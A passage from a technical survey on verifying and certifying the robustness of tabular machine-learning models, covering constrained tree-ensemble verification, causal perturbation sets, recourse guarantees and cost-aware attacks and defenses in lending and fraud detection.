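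Another type of solver checks logical formulas that contain arithmetic. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses one to check a four-input, 100-tree model of sideways ground movement in earthquakes. Each tree becomes nested "if, then, else" expressions, and limits on the inputs become extra conditions. The solver either returns a row that violates the requirement or proves that no such row exists within those limits.

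XGBoost stores numbers with 32 bits, while the solver calculates exactly, so the two could place a row very close to a threshold on different sides of it. The paper avoids this by rounding the thresholds and inputs to XGBoost's format before the proof begins.

Devos and colleagues build rules into Veritas, a search designed for tree ensembles. Veritas chooses one leaf from each tree in turn and always extends the combination that might still reach the highest output. It checks each partial combination against the rules, because filtering only the final results would waste time on large regions without feasible rows. If a rule requires people to be over 60, for example, the search drops any combination with a leaf for people under 50, along with everything that could be built from it.

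The test must keep every partial combination that some feasible row can reach. This is easy to check when the rules only limit single fields, but in general, deciding whether a box contains a row that obeys all the rules can be a hard logical problem. Devos and colleagues use the method with fairly simple rules. One model predicts a video's view count using 330 columns, each recording whether a particular word appears in the title or description. They searched for the words that would raise the prediction most, with a limit on how many could be added. Starting from "epic" and "challenge", the search added "album", "video" and "remix", which raised the prediction almost 100,000-fold.

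Veritas can also be stopped early, in which case it gives an upper limit on the model's output over the rows that obey the rules. If this limit is below the threshold for a different decision, that proves none of those rows gets a different decision.

### Why boxes stop being exact

The fast method of Chen and colleagues relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share at least one point. In any single column, each box covers an interval. The highest lower end and the lowest upper end belong either to the same box or to two boxes that overlap, so the highest lower end is no higher than the lowest upper end, and any value between them lies in every interval. Choosing such a value for each column gives a row that lies in every box.

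Each leaf is a box, and the region where two leaves overlap is also a box. A verifier can therefore find the possible combinations of leaves by checking them in pairs, comparing each shared box with the leaves of the next tree. A rule between fields can break this property, because the part of a box that obeys the rule is usually not a box.

Suppose a lender records what shares of an applicant's debt come from a mortgage, a car loan and credit cards, and the three shares must add up to 1. Each of three trees tests a different share and outputs −1 if it is above 0.4 and +1 otherwise. The model adds 2 to the sum of these outputs. It rejects an applicant only if all three shares are above 0.4, which is impossible because they would add up to more than 1.2.

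If an applicant's shares are all one third and the ball has radius 0.2, any two shares can exceed 0.4 together, as in 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. Every pair of leaves therefore passes the test, even if the verifier applies the rule to each pair. The fast method would treat all three leaves as sharing a feasible row, and the proof would fail. A mixed-integer program with the added constraint that the shares sum to 1 would find that no such row exists.

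Any certificate the fast method gives is still valid, because the method covers all the combinations that can occur, as well as some that can't. But a failed proof is no longer guaranteed to point to a real counterexample, even when the method examines every combination.

A compromise is to use the rules to shrink the boxes, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does for neural networks. It takes one linear rule at a time, calculates how far each column can move without breaking the rule, and cuts the column's interval to that range. If this leaves an interval's lower bound above its upper bound, the region contains no feasible row and needs no further checking.

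Clipping would be enough in the example of the three shares. If the car loan and credit cards each account for more than 0.4, the mortgage's share must be below 0.2, but its leaf requires more than 0.4, so the combination is impossible. But if two columns must be equal and both run from 0 to 1, clipping can't shrink either interval, even though the feasible rows form only a diagonal line across the box. The clipped box always contains every feasible row, so a proof that covers the box is valid, but impossible rows left in it may still prevent a proof.

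### Rules that are wrong

If a verifier uses rules, its certificate is only as reliable as those rules. Leaving out a true rule can cause false alarms. Including a false rule is worse, because the verifier then skips rows that could occur, and the certificate doesn't cover them.

This matters when software derives the rules from data. Ben-Tov and colleagues use denial constraints, which list comparisons that cannot all be true of a pair of rows. For example, a rule might be that two loans with the same amount, rate and term cannot have different instalments. The software accepts rules that a small share of the data violates, so that a few recording errors don't hide a real pattern. This is sensible for an attack, where a false rule may only cause the search to miss some counterexamples, but in a certificate the rows that violate the rule may belong to real people.

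A set of rules can be judged by its completeness, the share of genuine rows that obey it, and its soundness, the share of impossible rows that break it. For a certificate, completeness matters more. Ranges taken from data can also be incomplete. For example, the maximum age of 81 in the diabetes data would exclude a genuine older patient. For Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues took each field's limits from the most extreme values in the training data.

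A correct equation can be too strict when recorded values are rounded. The exact instalment on the $10,000 loan is $332.1431, but the file records $332.14. A verifier that required exact equality would exclude the recorded row, so the rule should allow a difference of up to half a cent.

A lender can safely base a certificate on a doubtful rule by enforcing the rule before the model runs. If the software sends every application that breaks the rule to staff, the model classifies only rows that obey it, and the proof covers all such rows within the ball. Staff then decide the applications of genuine applicants who break the rule, and the certificate doesn't cover those decisions.

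## What if one feature causes another, or a real change should alter the decision?

When applicant A's income falls, the lender's software recalculates the debt-to-income ratio. A's savings will probably fall too, but no formula gives the amount, because it depends on which expenses A cuts and which A pays from savings. A certificate that lets every column change independently accounts for neither connection.

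### Editing a record and changing what it measures

A structural causal model describes how features cause one another. It calculates each feature from its direct causes plus a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the feature. Suppose x1 is an applicant's income and x2 is the applicant's savings, both scaled, and

x1 = u1

x2 = 2·x1 + u2

An applicant with an income of 0.30 and savings of 0.70 has u1 = 0.30 and u2 = 0.10. The positive u2 means this person has saved more than their income alone would predict.

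If a clerk types an income of 0.25 instead of 0.30, only the recorded income changes, and savings stay at 0.70. If the applicant's income really falls to 0.25, savings fall to 0.60. An L-infinity ball suits typing errors, which can occur in each column separately, but a pay cut changes income and savings together.

Researchers call a change to the thing itself an intervention. A hard intervention sets a feature to a fixed value and cuts its links to its causes. An additive intervention, such as the pay cut, shifts a feature by some amount and leaves every link in place. To find the resulting row, one works out the noise terms from the current row, makes the change, and recalculates the features in causal order.

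In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) define the people similar to a given person as all the rows that additive interventions of total size at most ε can produce from that person's row. In the example, if each noise term can change by up to 0.05, income can change by up to 0.05 and savings by up to 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. The reachable rows form a slanted region in which savings tend to rise and fall with income.

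An L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 is a square with the same area as the slanted region, but half of that region lies outside it. The square also contains rows outside the slanted region, such as one where income rises by 0.05 and savings fall by 0.05, which would require u2 to drop by 0.15. A ball of radius 0.15 contains the whole slanted region but has nine times its area.

The mismatch can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The table shows two possible approval rules for the applicant with income 0.30 and savings 0.70, who passes both by 0.10.

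| The model approves if | Largest fall in the score, square | Largest fall in the score, slanted region |
|---|---|---|
| savings > 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| savings − 2 × income > 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Under the savings rule, the applicant has a certificate at ε = 0.05 but could still lose the loan after a pay cut and some bad luck. The other rule depends only on u2, so the applicant keeps the loan under any change in the slanted region, but the proof for the square fails.

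When the causal equations are linear, a mixed-integer program can search the slanted region exactly. It treats u1 and u2 as the variables and replaces the condition "savings > 0.60" with 2·u1 + u2 > 0.60.

### A change of category and its effects

Categorical features can also cause other features. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) builds a causal perturbation set for people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender. The method keeps the attribute's recorded value, replaces every other feature with its noise term, and measures distance using these values together. The set contains all rows within distance Δ, converted back to ordinary features.

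Here the distance between genders is zero, so the set always includes the person's counterfactual twin, the row the same person would have had with the other gender. The full set is the union of the regions of small numerical changes around each twin. Changing any other category has a positive distance, so a small enough radius rules it out. At a larger radius Δ, with Euclidean distance, a category change of size d leaves a radius of √(Δ² − d²) for numerical changes.

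One of the paper's examples has an attribute S, which is 0 or 1, and two numerical features:

X1 = 2·S + U1

X2 = S − X1 + U2

Suppose a person has S = 0, X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, so both noise terms are 1. The twin has S = 1, X1 = 3 and X2 = −1. A model that approves anyone whose X1 + X2 is above 1.5 refuses this person, whose sum is 1, and approves the twin, whose sum is 2. The model never uses S, so it would pass any test that changed only the S column.

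A linear model can treat twins alike even if it uses features that S affects, as long as the effects cancel. For example, if S raises X1 by 2 and lowers X2 by 1, the score X1 + 2·X2 stays the same. The paper concludes that the model must avoid every feature that S affects, which is too strict.

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues also propose a training method, CAPIFY, which penalizes a model for errors on twins and for sharp changes near them. The table compares it with ordinary training. A data row fails if any row in its causal set of radius 0.05 gets a different decision.

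| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CAPIFY | Failing rows, ordinary | Failing rows, CAPIFY | Failing on twins alone, ordinary | Failing on twins alone, CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 78% | 21% | 7% | 18% | 3% |
| Compas | 68% | 63% | 21% | 6% | 17% | 1% |
| Loan (partly synthetic) | 85% | 70% | 35% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| Synthetic, linear | 68% | 62% | 44% | 19% | 43% | 15% |
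| Synthetic, nonlinear | 71% | 45% | 57% | 38% | 54% | 36% |

Most failures come from the twins. With gender held fixed, only 4% of Adult rows failed under ordinary training. CAPIFY's gain comes with little loss of accuracy on Adult but a large loss elsewhere, and on the nonlinear data fewer than half of its decisions are correct. Adversarial training on an ordinary ball did not reliably help, and on the linear data it raised the failing share from 44% to 90%.

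These shares are measurements, and Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that CAPIFY has no theoretical guarantee. For Adult and Compas, they took the causal graph from earlier work and used the resulting model for both training and evaluation, so an error in that graph would not show up in the table.

### Balls shaped by correlations

Another way to get a slanted region is to take its shape from the data. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows all changes δ with

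√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ε

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how strongly each pair of columns varies together. The ball is wide in the directions where real rows differ and narrow in the others. It requires no causal graph.

In the income and savings example, suppose u1 and u2 are independent and each have variance 1. If income changes by a and savings by b, the squared distance used for the correlation-shaped ball is a² + (b − 2a)². Here a is the change in u1 and b − 2a is the change in u2, so the ball is the same as the causal set except that it limits their combined straight-line distance rather than the larger of the two changes.

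The same correlations could also arise if savings produce income, through interest for example. Suppose x1 = 0.4·x2 + v1, where x2 has a variance of 5 and v1 a variance of 0.2. The covariance matrix is the same as before, and if the noise is Gaussian, the two models generate data with the same distribution.

The two models give different distances when an applicant gets a raise of 0.05. In the original model, savings rise by 0.10, and the new row is at distance 0.05. In the reversed model, savings don't change, and the distance is 0.11. The lender can't tell from the correlations whether a ball of radius 0.05 covers the raise.

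Erdemir and colleagues certified neural networks that detect spammers on Twitter from 31 numerical features. For a network trained on ordinary balls, they certified 34.7% of 1,000 spammers on the ordinary ball and 80.2% on the correlation-shaped one, both with a radius of 0.3. The two balls around each spammer contain different rows, so the higher percentage, which they present as better certification, may only mean that the correlation-shaped ball contains fewer rows that fool the network.

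Comparing two networks on the same ball is more informative. Training on correlation-shaped changes raised the certified share from 34.7% to 43.0% on the ordinary ball, but only from 80.2% to 81.3% on the correlation-shaped one. With randomized smoothing, the share rose more, from 66.5% to 90.1%, for noise shaped by the correlations among legitimate users.

Erdemir and colleagues treated all the columns as continuous, although 14 of them hold whole numbers. For German credit, they dropped the categories that have no natural order. Their argument that nearby rows are realistic also assumes that the data follow a bell curve.

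### When nobody knows the causes

The main objection to causal sets is that people seldom know the true causal model. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, no method can guarantee that a recommended change will get someone a better decision.

More data may not show how changing one feature would affect another for a particular person. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) describes two models that have the same causal graph and predict the same data and the same results for every possible experiment. In both, a third feature depends for some people on a random number between 0 and N. One model uses the number itself and the other uses N minus the number, so the results look the same across a population. But for a person whose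 number is 0, changing the first feature would make the third feature 0 in one model and N in the other.

Several approaches provide only a weaker guarantee. Karimi and colleagues look for changes that succeed with high probability. One of their methods averages over many plausible equations, and another uses the average effect of a change on similar people.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi learn the distance from labeled pairs of rows. On the Adult dataset, at a radius of 0.1, the learned distance correctly classified pairs as similar or not 94.8% of the time when the labels were exact distances, and 82.2% when they were only "similar" or "not similar". The labels came from an assumed causal model, so the test doesn't show how well human judgments would work. A distance that is wrong for 18% of pairs may be good enough for training, but a proof about the set of people it classifies as similar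 could miss some who belong in that set.

A third reply is to treat errors in the equations as extra noise, as *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) does for models that describe one system at different levels of detail. Suppose the true coefficient in the savings equation is 2.2 and the lender uses 2. When income moves by up to 0.05, the lender's equation is off by up to 0.01. Letting u2 move by up to 0.06 instead of 0.05 covers the error. The proof still holds as long as the lender can bound the error. If the lender is unsure which feature causes the other, it can certify the sets from both models, and the proof then holds if either model is right.

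Some evidence suggests that software can learn at least the order of causes from data. In *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction* (2026), XGBoost and the foundation model TabPFN lost accuracy when an intervention changed how one feature in a chain of three produced another, while a model that had learned a causal order stayed reasonably accurate. But the order alone doesn't give the coefficients that determine the slanted region.

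### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Even with a perfect causal model, we'd still need to know whether the decision should stay the same for every reachable row. Suppose the law forbids lending to anyone under 18, and a model refuses all minors and approves everyone else. If the age column spans 80 years, a radius of 0.05 is four years, so nobody between 14 and 22 has a certificate at that radius. If 10% of applicants are in that range, the model's certified accuracy is 90%, even though all its decisions are correct.

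If 2% of applicants are minors, a model that approves everyone has a certified accuracy of 98%. Approving minors breaks the law, but this model can score higher than one that correctly rejects them, because it has no decision boundary. Any model that gives both decisions has a boundary, and rows close enough to it cannot be certified. Where the decision should change, a certificate that covers both sides would prove that the model is wrong on one of them. The lender can avoid the problem by starting each adult's age interval no lower than 18.

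A clinical cut-off is different because measurements are uncertain. Suppose a guideline recommends treatment at a blood pressure of 140 or more, and a cuff can be off by 6. If a patient's reading is 138, the true pressure could be on either side of the cut-off, so a model that follows the guideline cannot have a certificate for the whole range of error. The failed proof is still useful because it identifies a patient who should have a second reading.

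Applicant B is a harder case, because a debt ratio of 0.35 could result from a lie or from paying off debt. Paying off debt makes B a better risk and justifies approval, whereas a lie leaves the risk unchanged, so B should be refused. The model receives the same row in both cases, so it has to make the same decision whatever ball is chosen. The lender can tell the cases apart by checking B's debts with a credit bureau, so that only real changes in debt change the debt ratio column.

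Researchers commonly require that an attacked row keep its true class. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) drop this requirement in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They count as an attack any feasible change that gets the attacker the desired decision within a budget. They argue that such a change is a real threat whatever the true class of the new row.

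This definition works well for payment fraud. A thief who switches phones or changes the amount from $200 to $2,000 is still a thief, so the true class rarely changes. Researchers also don't have to decide the true class of rows that exist only in a search. In lending, however, B's repayment would count as an attack, although the lender loses nothing by approving someone who has become a good risk. The true class therefore matters when the changes that win approval also reduce the harm the model is meant to prevent. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso note that misleading a classifier can be a form of redress for people it harms.

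### Proving that a change will win approval

Recourse is a change that a person can make to reverse an unfavorable decision. A robustness proof covers every row in a set, while a proof of recourse needs only one row that the model approves and that the person could feasibly reach. Hossain and colleagues produce proofs of recourse with CERBO, a method for training boosted trees that they published in November 2026.

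For each refused person, CERBO goes through the trees while keeping a box of rows and a running total. At each tree, it chooses a branch that the person can reach within their limit on changes, shrinks the box to the rows on that branch, and adds the lowest output still reachable there. If the final total is positive, moving to the nearest point in the box would get the person approved.

Suppose applicant B can move the inputs by at most 0.05 in total. The income tree already gives +1. B can't afford a home, so the second tree adds −1. At the third tree, CERBO chooses the branch with a debt ratio of at most 0.35, which adds +1. The total is +1, and the nearest point in the box has a ratio of 0.35, so this model is certain to approve B if B's monthly payments fall by $250.

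RABIT, the earlier training method that CERBO extends, adds up the worst output that B could reach in each tree, which gives −1. This bound can never certify recourse for a refused person, because doing nothing is always allowed and so the bound is never above the person's present score.

The experiments measure the size of a change by adding up the percentile points by which it moves each feature. With a limit of 10 points on FICO, a credit data set, an XGBoost model was 72.8% accurate, and 9% of the people it refused could get approved by a change within that limit. With a CERBO model, that share rose to 91%, and accuracy was 71.9%.

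The certificates miss some people who have recourse. Across four data sets, an exact solver found that 79% of the refused people it checked had recourse under CERBO's models. A heuristic search found recourse for 77%, and the certificates covered 57%.

CERBO can also guarantee a rate of recourse among future applicants. It tests candidate models on a separate sample and chooses one whose rate is high enough to allow for chance variation in that sample. In simulations, it could guarantee recourse to 70% of refused people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for RABIT. The guarantee applies to the population, not to any particular person, and does not require equal rates across groups.

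CERBO's guarantees do not cover causal effects. If B takes a second job, income and savings may both change, but the method changes each feature separately and assigns each change its own cost. Hossain and colleagues point out that reversing a decision does not necessarily improve the outcome the model predicts.

The easiest change that gets a person approved is also fragile, because it stops right at the decision boundary. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions about how difficult changes are and how features affect one another, even a tiny difference in a person's features can make such a change fail. If B pays $250 less, any fall in income would bring a refusal. To keep the approval even if monthly income falls from $5,000 to $4,800, B would have to pay $320 less.

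Such a safety margin requires approvals that hold throughout a region. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that robust recourse may not exist for anyone, even when everyone has recourse. A lender could therefore ask for one proof that approved applicants won't lose the loan through small misfortunes, and another that refused applicants have a manageable way to get a loan.

### Justified boundaries and erratic ones

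A failed certificate shows that a decision boundary is nearby, but not whether the decision should change there. Chandra and colleagues look for glitches, in which the output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as one feature increases slightly. A university's admissions model has a glitch if it rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. An ordinary cut-off at 8.65 also separates students with almost equal grades, but it isn't a glitch because the decision changes only once.

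The size of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in output, divided by the distance between the outer rows, so large reversals over short distances produce the biggest glitches. A model has no glitch in a feature if its output never falls, or never rises, as that feature increases.

Chandra and colleagues found a narrow range in which a breast-cancer model's predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again as the cell outlines became more irregular. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

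Chandra and colleagues also applied their check of nearby training labels to ten models and searched for glitches near the same test rows. Of the 5,440 rows where the decision could change within the ball, 4,335 had training rows of both classes nearby. They found only 177 glitches. Two models account for more than half of the 5,440 rows and have no glitches. In the other eight, just over half of the rows where the decision could change had training rows of both classes nearby.

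A glitch can still be correct. If both low and high values of a blood test indicate disease, the right decision changes twice as the value rises, and a narrow healthy range could look like a glitch. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the behavior is correct, as the oncologists did.

Finding glitches is NP-complete, even for trees four levels deep, but the search handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half. It can also run on a limited region. If a certificate fails for one applicant, a lender could search that applicant's ball for a double reversal before retraining the model to remove the boundary.

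## Can a certificate be stated in terms of what changes cost?

Applicant B could get the loan by falsely claiming to own a home, at a distance of 1, or by cutting debt payments to $1,750 a month, at a distance of 0.05. Suppose the forged document needed for the lie costs B $300 and paying off enough debt costs $3,000. The lie is then ten times cheaper, although it is 20 times farther away. A lender worried about fraud would rather have a proof that covers every change B could make for a certain amount of money.

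### Prices instead of distances

In image recognition, a small distance stands for a change that nobody would notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that this makes little sense for tabular data. In their example, a thief wants to get a $200 payment from an Android phone past a bank's fraud detector. It is unclear whether changing the payment to $201, or the phone to an iPhone, would be noticeable, but the thief cares about the price of each change, not whether it is noticeable. Early research on attacks against classifiers looked for the cheapest change, but most researchers switched to distances after the discoveries about images.

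Let c(x, x′) be the price of turning row x into row x′, which is zero only if nothing changes. An attacker with budget b succeeds if some feasible row x′ satisfies

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and c(x, x′) ≤ b

The counterpart of the minimal radius r* is c*, the lowest cost of any feasible change that alters the decision. A certificate for budget b proves that no feasible change costing b or less alters the decision, and it exists whenever b is below c*.

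Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso usually assume that prices add up across features. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and the price doesn't have to grow in step with the distance. One of their examples is a scheme in which people with poor credit scores pay someone with an excellent score to share a credit account. They assume, for illustration, that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from s to s′ then costs

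$10,000 × log₂((1 − s) ÷ (1 − s′))

Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, a change one-fifth the size. So no single radius on the score matches a $10,000 budget for both people.

### When some attacks are worth more than others

A thief will spend more to get a $2,000 payment through than a $15 one. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso therefore define the utility of an attack as gain minus cost:

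u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least τ, the smallest acceptable profit. If the changes don't affect the gain, this condition is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, which gives each row its own budget.

For IEEE-CIS, a data set of online payments, they estimate that disguising the type of device costs $0.10, using a new email domain $0.20, and using a different type of stolen card $20. A thief who only wants to break even can afford the first two changes on a $15 payment, and all three on a $2,000 payment. A certificate for a $10 budget therefore covers nearly every change worth making on the $15 payment, but it doesn't cover changing the card, which would be worthwhile on the $2,000 payment.

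### Bots, payments and home loans

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso built an attack that starts from a row, tries changing one feature at a time, and picks the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. It repeats this until the decision changes or the money runs out. They ran it on the payments, on Twitter accounts run by people or bots, and on home loan applications.

On the Twitter data, an attacker with $1,000 to spend per account fooled the models on 80% of the accounts they had classified correctly. When the attacker could spend no more than the gain from an account, valued by its number of followers, the success rate fell to 22%. On the payment data, the attacker could alter nearly every row to fool TabNet, a neural network, at an average profit of $125.

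The simplest defense is to blank out every feature the attacker can change. The table gives the average accuracy with and without those features.

| Data set | All features | Changeable features blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Online payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso tested no other defense for the Twitter accounts because blanking reduces accuracy so little. For the other two data sets, they trained TabNet on attacked rows, with one budget for every row or with budgets tied to the attacker's gain. A single budget worked against attackers who could spend no more than that. But one home loan model trained with a budget of $4,000 let profit-seeking attackers earn more than they could from an undefended model. Tying the budget to the size of the loan worked better. Even a model trained only against attackers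 who wanted a profit of $1 million reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without losing accuracy.

The only evidence for these defenses is that attacks on them failed, which isn't a proof. The attack usually found a change that cost close to the minimum, but its changes cost 1.8 times the minimum on average and over 100 times the minimum in a few cases, so it can exceed its budget where a better search would succeed. The blanked-out model is the exception because it gives the same decision whatever the attacker does to the blanked features. That is a certificate for any budget, as long as the attacker can't change the other features.

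To measure the overspending, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso also ran a slower search that examines rows in order of cost. If this search checks every row within the budget and finds no change of decision, that proves none exists. This is practical when an attacker can change only a few categorical fields, as in the payments data. For numerical features, the search tries only values on a grid, so it can miss changes of decision at values in between. For a tree ensemble, trying the cheapest value in every interval between thresholds could close this gap.

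### A price for each category

The training method of Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso assumes that every change of category costs as much as the cheapest one. Later work on categorical data by Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues uses a table of prices with one entry for each pair of categories. A Yahoo email address costs $0.12 from an online shop, while an EarthLink address costs about $50 because it requires a subscription to an internet provider. Some other domains no longer accept new users, so their price is infinite. An expensive address is good evidence that a payment is honest, and a model trained with the full price table can keep using that evidence.

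They also transferred this robustness to tree ensembles. They first train a neural network whose first layer turns each category into an embedding. Training alternates between fitting the rest of the network to ordinary rows and adjusting the embeddings so that affordable changes do less harm. They then merge embeddings that lie close together and train ordinary trees on the result.

Merging embeddings is essential because a tree can put a threshold between two embeddings, however close they are. For sums of one-split trees on bank account applications, accuracy under attack was 48.3% without merging and 70.9% with merging at one of the stronger settings. Merging random embeddings didn't help. Once two categories share an embedding, switching between them doesn't change the tree's input, so the model is provably robust to those switches. Robustness to the other switches still has to be tested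 by attack.

| Data set and attacker's budget | Ordinary forest, no attack | Ordinary forest, attacked | Forest on merged embeddings, no attack | Forest on merged embeddings, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments, $10 | 83.6% | 48.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Bank account applications, $1 | 72.3% | 42.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 78.0% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 66.7% |

In the same experiments, training against a distance gave mixed results when the attacker faced prices. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained sums of one-split trees to resist changes bounded in L1 distance. On the payments data, these models classified 11.1% of rows correctly under attack, compared with 44.7% for undefended models of the same kind. They also did worse than undefended models on the other two data sets. Forests trained against an L-infinity ball lost no accuracy under attack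 on the two data sets where results are available, but their accuracy on the payments data was only 69.0%, compared with 81.0% for the forest on merged embeddings.

### Turning a budget into a box

The method of Chen and colleagues, which works for any box, can also check robustness against an attacker with a limited budget. The box extends as far in each direction as each feature could move if the attacker spent the whole budget on that feature. No feature can move further than this, so the box contains every row the attacker can reach within the budget. If the proof succeeds for the box, it therefore covers all of those rows.

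In the credit score example, a budget of $10,000 gives an interval that extends up to 0.75 for someone with a score of 0.5 and up to 0.95 for someone with a score of 0.9. If nobody would pay to lower their own score, the interval can start at the person's current score.

The box also contains rows that cost more than the attacker's budget, because it allows the whole budget to be spent again on each feature. Suppose applicant C rents, earns $40,000 a year and pays $2,000 a month on debts. All three of the lender's trees output −1. A false ownership claim costs $300, and a forged payslip that raises the stated income by up to $10,000 costs $400. The debt ratio stays above 0.35 even with the forged payslip, so C needs both forgeries to win approval. Together they cost $700, which exceeds a budget of $500. But each forgery alone is within the budget, so the box includes both at once and the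 proof fails.

The exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues avoids this problem if the user adds a constraint on the total price, but it is much slower on large ensembles. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that methods for proving robustness often scale poorly to tables with many columns and mixed constraints, which limits their use in finance.

Chen and colleagues suggest also using boxes to find a set of features that settles the decision once their values are fixed. For applicant B, home ownership and the debt ratio are such a set. The trees that use them both output −1, so the total stays negative whatever the other columns contain. If the lender verifies these two inputs, false entries elsewhere on the form cannot change B's refusal.

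### Training trees for uneven costs

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* uses such boxes in training. When the algorithm considers a split, it finds the training rows that an attacker could move across the threshold and places each on whichever side makes the split score worse. It then chooses the split that scores best with the rows placed this way.

The paper illustrates the benefit of training with the attacker's actual limits in an example with four rows and two features. Training with an L-infinity ball instead produces a split that classifies three of the four rows correctly. Judged by the ball, this accuracy stays at 75% under attack. But the real attacker can increase one feature by more than the ball allows, which moves another row across the split and lowers accuracy to 50%. Training with the attacker's actual limits produces a split that classifies all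 four rows correctly, with or without an attack.

The main test uses spam links on Twitter. The paper sorts the cost of raising or lowering each of 25 features into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high. For example, a spammer can drop hashtags at almost no cost, but certain changes to the pages behind the links would mean renting more servers. Each level has its own interval width, given as a percentage of the feature's range. In the table, the cost of evasion is the weighted sum of the scaled changes, with weights of 1 for negligible-cost changes, 2 for low and 4 for medium. High-cost changes are not allowed.

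| Training | Interval widths | Accuracy | Harmless links flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| L-infinity ball | 3% | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| L-infinity ball | 5% | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| L-infinity ball | 10% | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware | 8%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware | 12%, 6%, 3%, 0% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
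| Cost-aware | 32%, 16%, 8%, 0% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

An exact solver found the lowest-cost evasion for each tested row, so these figures are averages of c* under the assumed weights, and each row is certified for any budget below its own c*. The paper's headline result is the rise from 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6. Two of the models trained with an L-infinity ball are even harder to evade, but they flag far more harmless links. The strongest evidence for cost-aware training is the model with interval widths of 8%, 4%, 2% and 0%, which is more accurate than the model trained with a 3% ball and has a higher average evasion cost. Making the intervals much wider gave worse results.

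Part of the factor of 10.6 may come from model size, since the ordinary model has 30 trees of up to 8 levels and the others have 150 trees of up to 24 levels. A spammer incurs a cost of 0.106 by moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range. These costs are not in dollars, so evasion may still be cheap even though its cost in these units rose tenfold.

### Rewriting rules with a budget

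The cost of some changes depends on the row's original values or on the attacker's earlier changes. *Treant* (2019), a method for training decision trees, describes an attacker by a list of rewriting rules and a budget. Each rule has a precondition (the range of values a feature must have for the rule to apply), a range of amounts the attacker may add to that feature, and a cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order and as often as the budget allows.

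Suppose a tree assigns the row (6, 8) to class 1 because the first value is above 5. One rule lets the attacker lower the first value by up to 1, at a cost of 2, if it is between 6 and 10. Applying the rule once turns (6, 8) into (5, 8), which the tree puts in class 0, so the row has a certificate for any budget below 2. A budget of 4 would cover a second application, but the rule doesn't apply to a value of 5, so the first value can't fall any further. Starting from (7, 8), the attacker would have to apply the rule twice to change the class, at a total cost of 4.

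Separate intervals can't express a shared budget, as applicant C's two forgeries show, so *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* is not quite right to claim that its intervals can express everything that such rules can. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso list *Treant* among the methods that limit each feature separately, although its rules share one budget.

*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) presents a verifier, TreeCert, for attackers of this kind. It turns the tree into nested "if" statements and accepts any ordinary program as a description of the attacker. An attacker who follows rewriting rules is written as a loop that picks a rule whose precondition holds, changes the feature, subtracts the cost from the budget, and either repeats or stops. The program could also recalculate a debt ratio after each change to income or debt.

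TreeCert uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of values at once, because running the combined program once would test only one sequence of changes. In the small example with a budget of 4, the first value starts at 6, and after the loop the analysis represents it as the range from 5 to 6. The analysis then follows every branch of the tree that some value in this range could take. If all the leaves it reaches have the same class, no sequence of rules can change the decision.

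The analysis is sound, meaning that its ranges include everything the attacker can do, but they may also include things the attacker can't do. Suppose the analysis of applicant C's case records only that the housing answer could be "rents" or "owns" and that between $200 and $500 of the budget could be left. Because it doesn't record which amount goes with which answer, it allows for an applicant who has made the false claim and still has $500 to spend on a payslip. The proof then fails, as it did for the box. An analysis that tracks how the remaining money depends on the changes avoids this but takes more computation.

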